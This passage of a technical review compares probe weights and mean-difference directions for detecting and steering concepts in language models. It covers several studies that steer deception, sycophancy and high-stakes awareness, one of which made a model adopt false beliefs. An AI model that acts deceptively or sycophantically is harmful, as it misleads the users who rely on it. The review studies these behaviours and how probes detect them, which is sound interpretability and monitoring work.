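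An NIE of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that it made the model treat false statements like true ones on average. For example, if PD is −0.6 for false statements and 0.2 for true ones, and steering raises it to −0.2 for false ones, the NIE is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The NIE exceeds 1 if steering raises the average PD for false statements above the usual average for true ones.

By this measure, steering with the mean difference affected the model more than steering with the logistic weights or the CCS direction, although the mean difference classified statements about as accurately as the other probes. Marks and Tegmark steered with the plain mean difference, without the inverse-covariance correction they use for classification, so their result favours activation patterns over decoder weights for steering.

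### How far to move along each direction

The two-channel example showed that the ranking of two directions can depend on how experimenters match step sizes. Marks and Tegmark matched steps by the gap between the classes, so a step along a unit vector v had length vᵀΔμ, the distance between the two class averages along v. Under this rule, a step along the probe's weights w raises the probe's score by wᵀΔμ, the same amount as adding the full mean difference Δμ. Li and colleagues measured steps in standard deviations along v, so their step length was proportional to √(vᵀΣ_h v).

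The next table applies Li and colleagues' rule to the two-channel example, in which Δμ = (3, 0) and w = (1, 2). It gives the length and effect of a step along w as multiples of those for a step along Δμ.

| Rule | Length of the step | Effect if the network reads (1, 0) | Effect if the network reads (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| Class gap | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
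| Standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

If the network uses the optimal decoder, (1, 2), the probe weights steer clearly better than the mean difference at equal length, equally well under the class-gap rule, and slightly worse under the standard-deviation rule. The last two rules shorten the step along the weights because the classes are closer together, and the activations vary less, along w than along Δμ.

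The class-gap rule puts every direction except the mean difference, Δμ, at a disadvantage by giving it a shorter step. A direction at angle θ to Δμ gets a step cos θ times as long as the step along Δμ. If only the part of a step along Δμ affects behaviour, that direction has cos θ times the effect of the mean difference when the steps are equally long, but cos² θ times the effect under the class-gap rule. For a cosine of 0.3, the effect is 30% of the mean difference's with equal steps and 9% under the class-gap rule.

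The handicap also limits when the weights can win. Take the part of the network's readout that lies in the plane of Δμ and w, and let φ be its angle from Δμ, measured on the same side as θ and smaller than 90 degrees. Under the class-gap rule, the effect of the weights relative to the mean difference is

cos θ cos(φ − θ) / cos φ

Since cos φ = cos θ cos(φ − θ) − sin θ sin(φ − θ), this ratio exceeds 1 only if φ is larger than θ, meaning that the network's readout is tilted further from the mean difference than the probe's weights are. Even a network that used exactly the probe's weights would produce a tie. Under this rule, a win for the mean difference is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, while a win for the weights would be strong evidence.

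Tuning the strength separately for each direction removes the disadvantage, but the side effects may then differ between directions, as they did for Li and colleagues. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by comparing directions at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, where all vectors had the same length, the mean difference also steered more strongly overall than the Fisher discriminant, probably because there were too few examples to estimate the covariance reliably.

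### Detection and steering of three behaviours

These findings suggested that logistic weights are best for detecting a behaviour and mean differences are best for steering it. But the evidence came from different models, behaviours and measures. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested the idea on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three behaviours.

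For deception, the training data were 306 true facts, each cut off before the end. Each fact appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. For awareness of high stakes, the data were user messages about low-stakes situations, such as designing a park, or high-stakes ones, such as the possible failure of a dam. For sycophancy, the data were exchanges in which a professor stated a belief and the assistant replied. A reply was sycophantic if it agreed with a false belief and candid if it gave the truth. In 29% of the candid examples, the professor was right, so the assistant agreed there too.

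Bajwa and Poesio computed three directions for each behaviour. Two, the mean difference and the weights of a logistic probe, came from activations averaged over the tokens of a text. The third came from an attention-pooled probe, which learns how much weight to give each token while it learns to classify. They added each direction at five neighbouring layers and set the step size with the class-gap rule.

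To calculate the NIE, they replaced TRUE and FALSE with YES and NO. The model read a text without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present, for instance whether the assistant had been deceptive. The next table shows the results on texts from sources other than those of the training data. Detection is the AUROC without steering, and steering is the NIE for a step of two class gaps. Δμ is the mean difference, w is the logistic weights and "Att." is the attention-pooled probe.

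| Test texts | Detection: Δμ | w | Att. | Steering: Δμ | w | Att. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: same answer, different instructions | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Deception: role play | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes: real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy: arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 | 0.40 | about 0 | 0.77 |

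On the conversations about high stakes, the logistic weights were better at detection than the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737. But the mean difference had about four times the effect on the model's answers, with an NIE of 1.34 against 0.32.

The class-gap rule may account for part of this. If only the component along Δμ mattered, a ratio of 0.32/1.34 = 0.24 would correspond to a cosine of 0.49 between the two directions. With steps of equal length, the weights would then have had about half the effect of the mean difference instead of a quarter, so the mean difference would still have steered better.

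In the first deception test, the logistic weights moved the model's answers the wrong way. The NIE fell steadily from 0.09 at a step of −2 class gaps to −0.09 at +2. Belrose's theorem allows this kind of failure, since adding the weights can lower a readout that the mean difference would raise. But the effects were small for all three directions, and the test had only 54 examples.

Steering did not necessarily have a larger absolute effect in a test with an NIE of 1.34 than in one with an NIE of 0.35, because the measure divides by the difference in the model's answers to texts with and without the behaviour, and that difference may be small. On texts about high stakes that resembled the training data, the NIE of the mean difference ranged from −4.30 to 1.57. Since PD always lies between −1 and 1, it can change by at most 2, so the divisor was at most 2/(4.30 + 1.57) = 0.34. This does not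 affect the ranking of the directions within one test, because they all share the same divisor.

The choice of layers favoured the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio measured its effect at every layer and steered at the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect, which were 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two behaviours. They also used the mean difference to pick the detection layers: 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. The logistic weights might have steered better at other layers. They call this bias mild, but they did not repeat the comparison at layers chosen for the weights.

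### Sycophancy and the averaging of tokens

For sycophancy, the attention-pooled probe steered the model's answers best. Its NIE on the arithmetic texts rose from 0.54 at a step of one class gap to 0.77 at two. The mean difference gave erratic results, with an NIE of 0.22 at half a class gap, −0.92 at one and 0.40 at two. A linear readout can't explain these numbers, because it would change in proportion to the step.

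Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data, in which replies follow a template such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and only the last word or number distinguishes a sycophantic reply from a candid one. Averaging over a dozen tokens dilutes the signal from that token. The attention-pooled probe can learn to concentrate on the answer, and in one example it gave the answer token 38% of the total weight.

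This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the other tokens had the same average activation in both classes, including them in the average would shorten the mean difference without changing its direction. But the professor is never right in the sycophantic examples and is right in 29% of the candid ones. Earlier tokens of the reply may carry information about whether the professor is right, so the averaged mean difference could partly represent the falsehood of the professor's claim instead of the assistant's agreement with it.

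Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with a mean difference taken only at the last token, which would have been a useful test because it was the best detector of sycophancy on the arithmetic texts, with an AUROC of 0.879. They excluded last-token directions because they added each vector at every token, and because last-token probes had done poorly in earlier work. The attention-pooled probe's better steering may therefore be due to its choice of tokens, and doesn't show that classifier weights are better for steering sycophancy. The logistic weights computed from averaged activations hardly changed the model's answers.

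### Answers about a text and newly written text

The NIE measures how the model judges an existing text, which may not match what it writes. Bajwa and Poesio therefore also generated replies with the steered model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 replies per setting for the behaviour and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

Steering changed the replies much less than it changed the answers. In the real conversations about high stakes, a step of two class gaps along the mean difference had produced an NIE of 1.34 on the answers, but it raised the average rating for the behaviour in the replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. The logistic weights raised it to 1.75. The mean difference also lowered coherence from 6.21 to 3.92, while the other two directions barely affected it.

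On prompts similar to the training data, the mean difference did change what the model wrote about high-stakes situations. It raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54, compared with 5.25 for the logistic weights and 5.29 for the attention-pooled probe. This is the study's clearest case of the mean difference being the best direction for both answers and replies.

The ratings for deception weakly favour the logistic weights instead. In the role-play test, steps towards deception raised the average from 6.71 to at most 7.88 with the logistic weights and 7.33 with the mean difference. A step of two class gaps away from deception along the mean difference gave an even higher rating, 7.96, but coherence fell to 2.96. In the other deception test, the highest averages were 3.54 with the logistic weights and 2.92 with the mean difference, up from 2.12. With only 24 replies per setting and a rater that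 nobody had checked against human ratings, differences this small are not good evidence that either direction steers better.

For sycophancy, the two measures give opposite results. At one class gap, the mean difference raised the sycophancy rating from 1.04 to 9.42, so the model almost always adopted the professor's false belief. But the NIE at this setting was −0.92, meaning the model became less likely to call a text sycophantic. Coherence also fell from 8.17 to 4.17. At two class gaps, both ratings dropped to 1 because the replies had become incoherent. The attention-pooled probe had the largest effect on the model's answers, but the sycophancy rating of the replies stayed close to 1.

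Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the measure should fit the purpose, so someone who wants to change a model's behaviour should look at what it writes. By that standard, the mean difference had a large advantage for high stakes on familiar prompts, but elsewhere it had either no advantage or one that came with drawbacks. The experiments tested only whether steering could produce a behaviour. Safety applications more often need to suppress one, and the best direction for that might be different.

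### A comparison over 150 concepts

Three behaviours are too few to tell how often each direction steers better. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions on 150 concepts, from the use of emojis to writing like a lawyer. For each concept, they computed both directions from 50 texts with it and 50 without. They generated these texts following AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark for steering methods.

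The steered models then responded to 50 everyday prompts at many steering strengths. A language model sorted the responses into three groups: those that lacked the concept, those that expressed it and still answered the prompt, and those that were incoherent or irrelevant. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. Fan and colleagues left out prompt-concept pairs where the model succeeded without steering. The table gives the share of successful responses.

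| Model | Mean difference | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The probe's weights steered slightly better than the mean difference in two of the three models, Llama and Gemma. This ranking changed little with the kind of concept. In Qwen, the mean difference did better for formatting, for tone and structure, and for personas and topics. In Llama, the weights did better in all three categories, and in Gemma they did worse only for personas and topics, by 0.2 points. Both directions did worst on formatting.

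The small number of training texts may explain why the directions performed so similarly in Gemma and Llama. Fan and colleagues trained their probes on only 100 activations with 2,000 to 3,000 entries each, so the probe weights may lie close to the mean difference. Li and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of activations with only 128 entries each, so those probes could correct for much more of the covariance. But Fan and colleagues don't report the angles between their directions, and this explanation doesn't account for the large difference in Qwen.

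The success rates also depend on the strengths that Fan and colleagues chose. They did not scale the vectors to a common length, and they used 45 strengths for the mean difference and 18 for the weights. In Qwen and Gemma, the weights needed values of α about 20 times as large to have a comparable effect. Success first rises with strength, then falls as the responses become incoherent. The overall rates appear to combine all strengths. If so, a direction gets a lower rate when a larger share of its strengths are too weak or too strong, even if it works just as well at its best strength. Differences of one or two points are therefore hard to interpret. The eight-point difference in Qwen is harder to dismiss, but it could also come partly from the choice of strengths.

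The useful range of strengths varied considerably between concepts and somewhat between prompts. A fairer test would be to choose the best strength for each concept and direction on one set of prompts, then compare the directions on another set.

### A task in which neither direction helped

Sometimes a probe detects a concept well but no available direction steers it. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, studied this with ChainSearch, an arithmetic task based on the numbers round of the television show *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and must combine them to reach a target. If a calculation leads to a dead end, the model can go back to an earlier state. Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter network from scratch on the task, and it solved 71% of new problems.

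They looked for directions related to two kinds of correctness: whether the current state can still lead to the target, and whether the final answer will be right. Linear probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early in the reasoning and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. If detection were enough for steering, steering should have had a good chance of working here.

Nwadike and colleagues compared the probe's weights with the mean difference and with a vector that they optimised directly. They kept the network fixed and adjusted only this added vector to raise the probability of a correct final answer. This method needs no assumption about how the network uses the concept, but it takes too much compute for many experiments on large models because each adjustment requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

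They scaled all three vectors to length one and tried several strengths, positions in the reasoning and parts of the network. None of the vectors reliably helped. The mean difference corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones in its best result with attention heads on 256 test problems. The optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. The probe's weights, added at all 22 available heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. If each changed answer were equally likely to be corrected or spoiled, a split at least as uneven as three to seven would still occur about a third of the time, so we can't tell from this experiment which direction is better.

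The vectors changed the length of the network's reasoning and how often it backtracked, but adding them at more points mostly spoiled more answers. Choosing heads where the mean difference separated the classes well worked no better than choosing heads at random, and reversing the sign of the mean difference didn't consistently reverse its effect.

The failure of the optimised vector suggests that the problem wasn't just a poor estimate of the right direction. A signal that the search is going well may help the network decide whether to go back, but strengthening it doesn't supply the missing calculation. The evidence is limited, though, because Nwadike and colleagues optimised the vector with the network's earlier reasoning held fixed but tested it while the network wrote new reasoning. They also compared strengths on only 16 validation problems, so they could easily have missed a better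 one.

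## Where between the probe and the mean difference does intervention work best?

A third direction could steer better than both the probe's weights and the mean difference, Δμ. Raising the probe's ridge penalty produces candidates, because it gradually turns the weights towards Δμ. In November 2026, two groups published studies that measure how well intervention works along this path. In both, the best direction for intervention needed a larger penalty than the best direction for prediction, but an unlimited penalty was not always best.

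### The path from the probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length one, for a series of penalties λ. They express λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance of an entry,

τ = tr(Σ_W)/d

where the trace, tr, adds up the d variances on the diagonal of Σ_W. They tried 13 penalties from τ/1000 to 1000τ, and Δμ itself as the end of the path.

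The formula divides the component of Δμ along each principal component of the within-class scatter by e + λ, where e is the variance along that principal component and λ is the penalty. Multiplying the whole vector by λ does not change its direction, so up to scale each component keeps a fraction λ/(λ + e) of its size in Δμ.

| Variance of the component | Share kept at λ = τ | At 10τ | At 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
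| 0.01τ | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| τ | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 100τ | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000τ | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

At λ = τ, the direction keeps half of the mean difference along components with average variance and almost none of it along the components that vary most. At λ = 100τ, it is nearly the mean difference, except along the few components with very large variance.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

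Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, so that no direction does better just by disturbing the model more. They added a‖h‖w to the activation h, where w is the direction and a sets the strength, so a = 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as the activation. They measured the side effect by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, averaged over 200 sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they set K to the value produced by a fairly small push along Δμ.

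They estimate the effect at the chosen K by interpolating in √K, because for small pushes both √K and the effect on behaviour grow roughly in proportion to the strength. In an invented example, one strength gives K = 0.0004 and an effect of 0.2, and the next gives K = 0.0016 and an effect of 0.4. At K = 0.0009, √K is 0.03, halfway between 0.02 and 0.04, so the effect is about 0.3.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, a method for auditing claims about steering, give the reason for matching side effects instead of lengths. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v,

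K ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the activation. If g is the gradient of the behaviour, the push changes the behaviour by about c gᵀv. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

effect ≈ √(2K) × gᵀv / √(vᵀFv)

A direction steers well at a fixed K if the behaviour responds strongly to it and predictions on neutral text respond weakly. If length is fixed instead, a direction can rank highest just because the model is sensitive to it in every respect. The best direction at a fixed K is F⁻¹g, by the same derivation that gave the smallest move in standard units. The formula for the path contains neither F nor g, so only an experiment can show which point on the path comes closest to F⁻¹g.

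Two pushes with the same K on neutral sentences may still disturb the task by different amounts. The K values were also tiny, between 0.0013 and 0.0028, so the comparison covers only gentle steering.

### Detection and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. They computed the directions from half of the TruthfulQA questions and half of 2,000 Yelp reviews, and tested them on the rest. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they cut a review off after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

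The table gives the penalties at which detection and steering came within one standard error of their best values. The last two columns give steering effects as a percentage of the effect of Δμ. The last column uses the direction that steered best on one half of the test data and gives its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of the chosen direction |
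|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 21% | 101% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 25% | 110% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 64% | 107% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 156% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 100% | 127% |

In all six cases, steering worked best at a larger penalty than detection did, and the two ranges never overlapped. Detection was much worse at Δμ itself, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89.

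For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the effect of Δμ. No direction on the path beat Δμ by the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance as the minimum gain; the largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen. For sentiment, by contrast, the best probe had 99–111% of the effect of Δμ, and a direction between the two beat Δμ by 27–56%.

Gemma's mean difference steers the model toward true answers even though it barely detects truthfulness. Its AUROC was 0.596, close to chance. If the scores are normally distributed, the average scores of true and false answers differ by only a third of a standard deviation, compared with 2.6 standard deviations for the best probe. Gentle steering along this vector still raised the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one by a factor of about 1.8, as large an effect as in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker explain that Gemma's Δμ has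 a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model. Such a component adds noise when Δμ is used as a probe. If it also hardly disturbs neutral text, it barely weakens steering at a fixed side effect, because a larger step makes up for it.

Suppose the model responds only to the component of a push along Δμ. An intermediate direction can still beat Δμ if it allows a stronger push for the same side effect. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to Δμ that allows a push 1.2 times as strong would have 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times the effect of Δμ. For truthfulness in Qwen, this calculation predicted a ratio of 1.11 at 100τ, and the measured ratio was 1.12. For sentiment, where the rest of the push also steered the model, the predicted ratios at 100τ were 1.12 in Llama and 1.19 in Qwen, but the measured ratios were 1.29 and 1.51.

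Luo and colleagues' results support the idea that the component along the mean difference, Δμ, accounts for most of the steering effect. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with Δμ and with 960 random directions, comparing them at about the same side effect on neutral prompts. They made a third of the random directions by randomly flipping the signs of the paired-example differences that make up Δμ, then averaging them. Among these, the rank correlation between a direction's cosine with Δμ and its effect was 0.94. Only four of the 960 directions had a larger effect than Δμ, and their cosines with Δμ were all between 0.80 and 0.93.

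### Other texts, layers and strengths

The gain for sentiment may come largely from a mismatch between texts. Sadeghi and Becker computed the sentiment directions at the last token of the first 120 words of a review, but they steered on a much shorter prompt with a fixed ending. In a control experiment, they computed the directions at the last token of the steering prompt. The effect at λ = τ fell from 76–100% to 22–54% of the effect of Δμ. The gain of the chosen intermediate direction fell from 31% to 3% in Llama and from 56% to 31% in Qwen, and it disappeared in Gemma.

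Plausibly, a mean difference from full reviews contains parts that are irrelevant where steering is applied, and a moderate penalty removes some of them. A mean difference taken from that same place would have fewer such parts to remove. But the control also shortened the texts used to compute the directions, so it doesn't isolate the cause. For truthfulness, using matched texts meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt. This changed little in Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma it cut the effect of Δμ to a third, and an intermediate direction then steered 1.87 times as well as Δμ.

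Steering still worked best at larger penalties than detection did in all six matched cases, and the same pattern held across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten layers in each model with six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering was closer to Δμ than the best range for detection, although the two ranges overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ had almost no effect. Because these combinations share three models and two datasets, they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be.

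The exact location of the best steering direction was less consistent. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction beat Δμ by at least 10% at some layers, including layers 16 and 18 of Llama and most layers of Qwen. For sentiment, with the original texts, it did so at every layer where Δμ worked at all. The results also depended on the operation. With rotation towards a direction instead of vector addition, intermediate directions steered truthfulness 73% better than Δμ in Llama and 40% better in Qwen. But the rotation applied only to activations that met a certain condition. For intermediate directions, more of the task texts than of the neutral sentences met it, so the side effects on neutral text understated the size of the intervention.

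The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond in every case when the effects were read at a quarter to four times the original side effect. This range covers only weak steering. The mean difference in Li and colleagues' experiment had a side effect of 0.27, more than 20 times the highest level in this check, though on a different model and different text.

The split was weaker for a third concept, whether a model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions and collected one standard answer and five random samples for each. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct, steered towards "unknown", and counted how often the model declined to answer. They looked separately at uncertain errors, where at most two of the five samples repeated the model's wrong answer. The table gives the rise in refusals on these questions,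 in percentage points, at the same level of side effects.

| Model | Mean difference | Best probe | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 32 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 28 | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The probe was clearly worse only in Llama. One reason may be that the best penalty for detection was larger here, between 3τ and 32τ in at least part of the data, so the probe was already closer to Δμ. The labels are also close to the behaviour itself, since the models had declined to answer most of the "unknown" questions.

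### Moving the directions to another model

If two models represent a concept in similar ways, a direction from one should work in the other after a suitable conversion. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, introduced the conversion that Sadeghi and Becker use. The map from model A's activations to model B's converts steering vectors, and the transpose of the map back, M_BA, converts probes. The transpose appears when one writes A's activation as h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b in the probe's score:

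wᵀh_A ≈ (M_BAᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀb

The last term only shifts the score.

Chen and colleagues moved directions between smaller and larger models of the same family. A probe moved from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one worked about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a response worked well for some languages and poorly for others when moved between two sizes of Gemma 2. They tested probes and steering vectors on different models, so their results don't show which kind transfers better.

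Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and mean differences between their three models from different companies, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. They compared each imported direction with the receiving model's own for both concepts and all six ordered pairs of models. Imported probes kept 81–91% of the AUROC above chance. For example, if the receiving model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, an imported probe that keeps 85% of the part above chance has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.46 = 0.89. Imported mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

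These percentages measure different things, and AUROC overstates how much the probes kept. When AUROC is near its maximum of 1, a probe can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its AUROC above chance. The probes kept 65–79% of their separation, and in 9 of 12 cases this was a larger share than the steering vectors kept of their effect. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, and they describe the result as a tendency in three models.

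Using the wrong conversion could eliminate the effect of a direction moved from one model to another. Gemma's mean difference had 62–81% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference when it was converted as a displacement, but between −13% and 7% when it was converted as if it were a probe. Probes moved into Gemma as if they were displacements performed close to chance.

A vector imported from another model can also work without resembling the local one. The sentiment mean differences from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but they produced about 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker found that with a moderate penalty, the imported and local directions had positive cosines of up to 0.64. The mean differences probably pointed in different directions because a large component of Gemma's has little to do with sentiment.

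### A direction trained on interventions

The path between the probe and Δμ might miss the direction the network uses. Emneby and colleagues looked for that direction separately with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until interventions along it have the desired effect. They then checked how close ridge probes come to it.

They used their birth-year data from Llama-2-7B. The model reads a name followed by "was born in 19", and its probabilities for the next digit give an expected decade. To test a unit vector v, they took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and gave the first person's activation the second person's value along v:

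h₁ → h₁ + (vᵀh₂ − vᵀh₁)v

If the model gets the birth year from direction v, the swap should move its expected decade from 2 towards 8. The intervention error is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the second person's true decade.

The second test used a small transformer that predicts the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that switches between three unobservable states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, so one can calculate the correct prediction for any set of probabilities. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to read these probabilities, altered the activations to change the reading, and compared the network's new predictions with the correct ones. The errors in the two tests are on different scales.

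| Test and direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year: least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Birth year: best ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Birth year: DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |
| Hidden states: least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Hidden states: best ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Hidden states: DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

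For birth year, swapping values along the least-squares weights had no effect on the error, which was 13.7 with or without the intervention. The best ridge probe removed about half of the error, nine tenths of the reduction DAS achieved. Even so, the typical error fell only from 3.7 decades to 2.7, so no single direction gave full control over the predicted decade. The DAS direction was the best for intervention but the worst for prediction, much like Gemma's mean difference.

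The swap moves activations only a short distance along directions of low variance. The values of two random people typically differ by √2 times the standard deviation, which is 0.2 along the least-squares weights, 2.8 along the ridge weights and 4.1 along the DAS direction. The test therefore shows that natural variation along the least-squares weights doesn't affect the model's answer, but a longer push might. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison allowed longer pushes, up to the common side effect, and for truthfulness the effect was still close to zero at penalties below about 0.1τ.

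Emneby and colleagues also tested whether the least-squares probe might contain a useful direction hidden among useless ones. They reran DAS, restricting it to combinations of the 100 principal components with the largest least-squares weights. They found no direction that changed the predicted decade.

### Why prediction is a poor guide to the penalty

Least squares minimises the prediction error on the examples used to fit it, so any penalty makes prediction on those examples worse. But as the penalty grew, the intervention error fell at first and then rose.

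The usual way to choose a penalty is to test the probes on new examples. For birth year, this would have ruled out the least-squares probe, whose error was much larger on new people. For the small transformer, it would have favored the least-squares probe, even though that probe had no causal effect. Its error on sequences left out of the fit was 0.00043, about eleven times smaller than the best ridge probe's 0.0049. Testing on new examples can reveal weights that fit chance correlations, but it can't reveal weights on a direction the network doesn't use if that direction reliably varies with the target.

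In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. With weights this large, a minute change in the activation can change the probe's output probabilities while being too small to affect the rest of the network. The same weights make the probe accurate as long as the tiny variations follow the hidden states.

Intervention error rises at large penalties for a different reason. As the penalty grows, the ridge weights approach each component's covariance with the target, which is the activation pattern and the counterpart of Δμ for a numerical label. These covariances are large for high-variance components, even those weakly related to the target. In Llama-2-7B, the top principal component has a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. With 8,000 people and birth years scaled to a standard deviation of 1,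 chance alone gives this component a covariance of about 160/√8,000 = 1.8. A component with variance 1 can't have a covariance above 1, even if it predicts birth year perfectly.

Sampling noise distorts the pattern most along the components that vary most, while it distorts least-squares weights most along those that vary least. A moderate ridge penalty suppresses both kinds of noise. The best ridge probe, with λ/n = 1.25, divided the top component's covariance by about 25,571, which practically removed it.

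This also explains why a researcher can't find the best direction for intervention by maximizing variance. The least-squares weights failed along directions of tiny variance, while the ridge and DAS directions had variances of 3.8 and 8.3. But the top component has about 6,700 times the variance of the best ridge direction, which puts little weight on it. Variance along the ridge weights also keeps rising with the penalty, because a larger penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance components most. Choosing the ridge probe with the most variance would therefore always select the largest penalty available, beyond the point where interventions work best.

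The best penalty differed between the two studies. In Llama-2-7B, the top component alone raises the average variance per entry to at least 25,570/4,096 = 6.2, so the best penalty for birth year was at most 0.2 times the average variance. Sadeghi and Becker's best steering directions had penalties of 10 to 316 times the average within-class variance. The studies used different tests, but scaling the penalty by average variance also makes the results hard to compare, because one or two very large components can dominate the average. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that another way of estimating the covariance would place the directions differently along the path.

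A researcher who wants the best direction on the path therefore needs intervention data for the concept. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the probe with the lowest intervention error. They selected and evaluated their probes on the same data, which makes the chosen probe look slightly better than it is, but with only about a dozen candidates this can hardly explain a fall in error from 13.7 to 7.1. Someone with enough intervention data could also train a direction on it directly, as DAS does, but the ridge probe has the advantage of needing that data only to choose the penalty.

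Most probes are fitted logistic regressions, but neither study used one. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, and Emneby and colleagues used regression on numerical targets. The largest-margin direction, which a logistic probe can approach, lies on neither path. Gao and colleagues did steer with fitted logistic probes, but they chose each penalty by the probe's accuracy on separate data. They also set the strength of each push so that the probe's own probability reached 0.9999, or 0.0001 in the other direction, and counted this as success, so their formula guaranteed the 100% success rate in all eight tests. In a further test, a language model judged that the steered model's texts showed stronger sentiment than texts steered with another method of estimating directions, but that comparison did not include the mean difference. No one has yet tested whether a logistic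 probe steers best at a larger penalty than the one that makes it most accurate.

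## When does the mean difference mislead?

The mean difference, Δμ, contains everything that differs on average between the examples with a concept and those without it. If the examples with the concept are also longer and more formal, Δμ includes length and formality, whether or not the model uses them to produce the behaviour of interest. Collecting more examples of the same kind makes Δμ more precise but doesn't remove these differences.

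Haufe and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for brain recordings. When two brain processes tend to occur together, the activation pattern of one also highlights channels that belong to the other. The correlation may be natural, because the brain activates both processes at once, or artificial, because the experiment presented two kinds of stimulus together. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by analyzing the data. Haufe and colleagues still consider such a pattern interpretable, since every highlighted channel varies with the process under study. That is enough for mapping where a signal appears, but steering a model requires knowing what happens after the activations are changed.

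### What a correlation implies about causes

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions each kind of model allows. They call a channel relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the experimental condition, regardless of the other channels (a marginal association), and relevant in a decoding model if it still helps to predict the condition when all the other channels are known (a conditional association). The entries of Δμ measure marginal associations, while the weights of a well-fitted probe reflect conditional ones.

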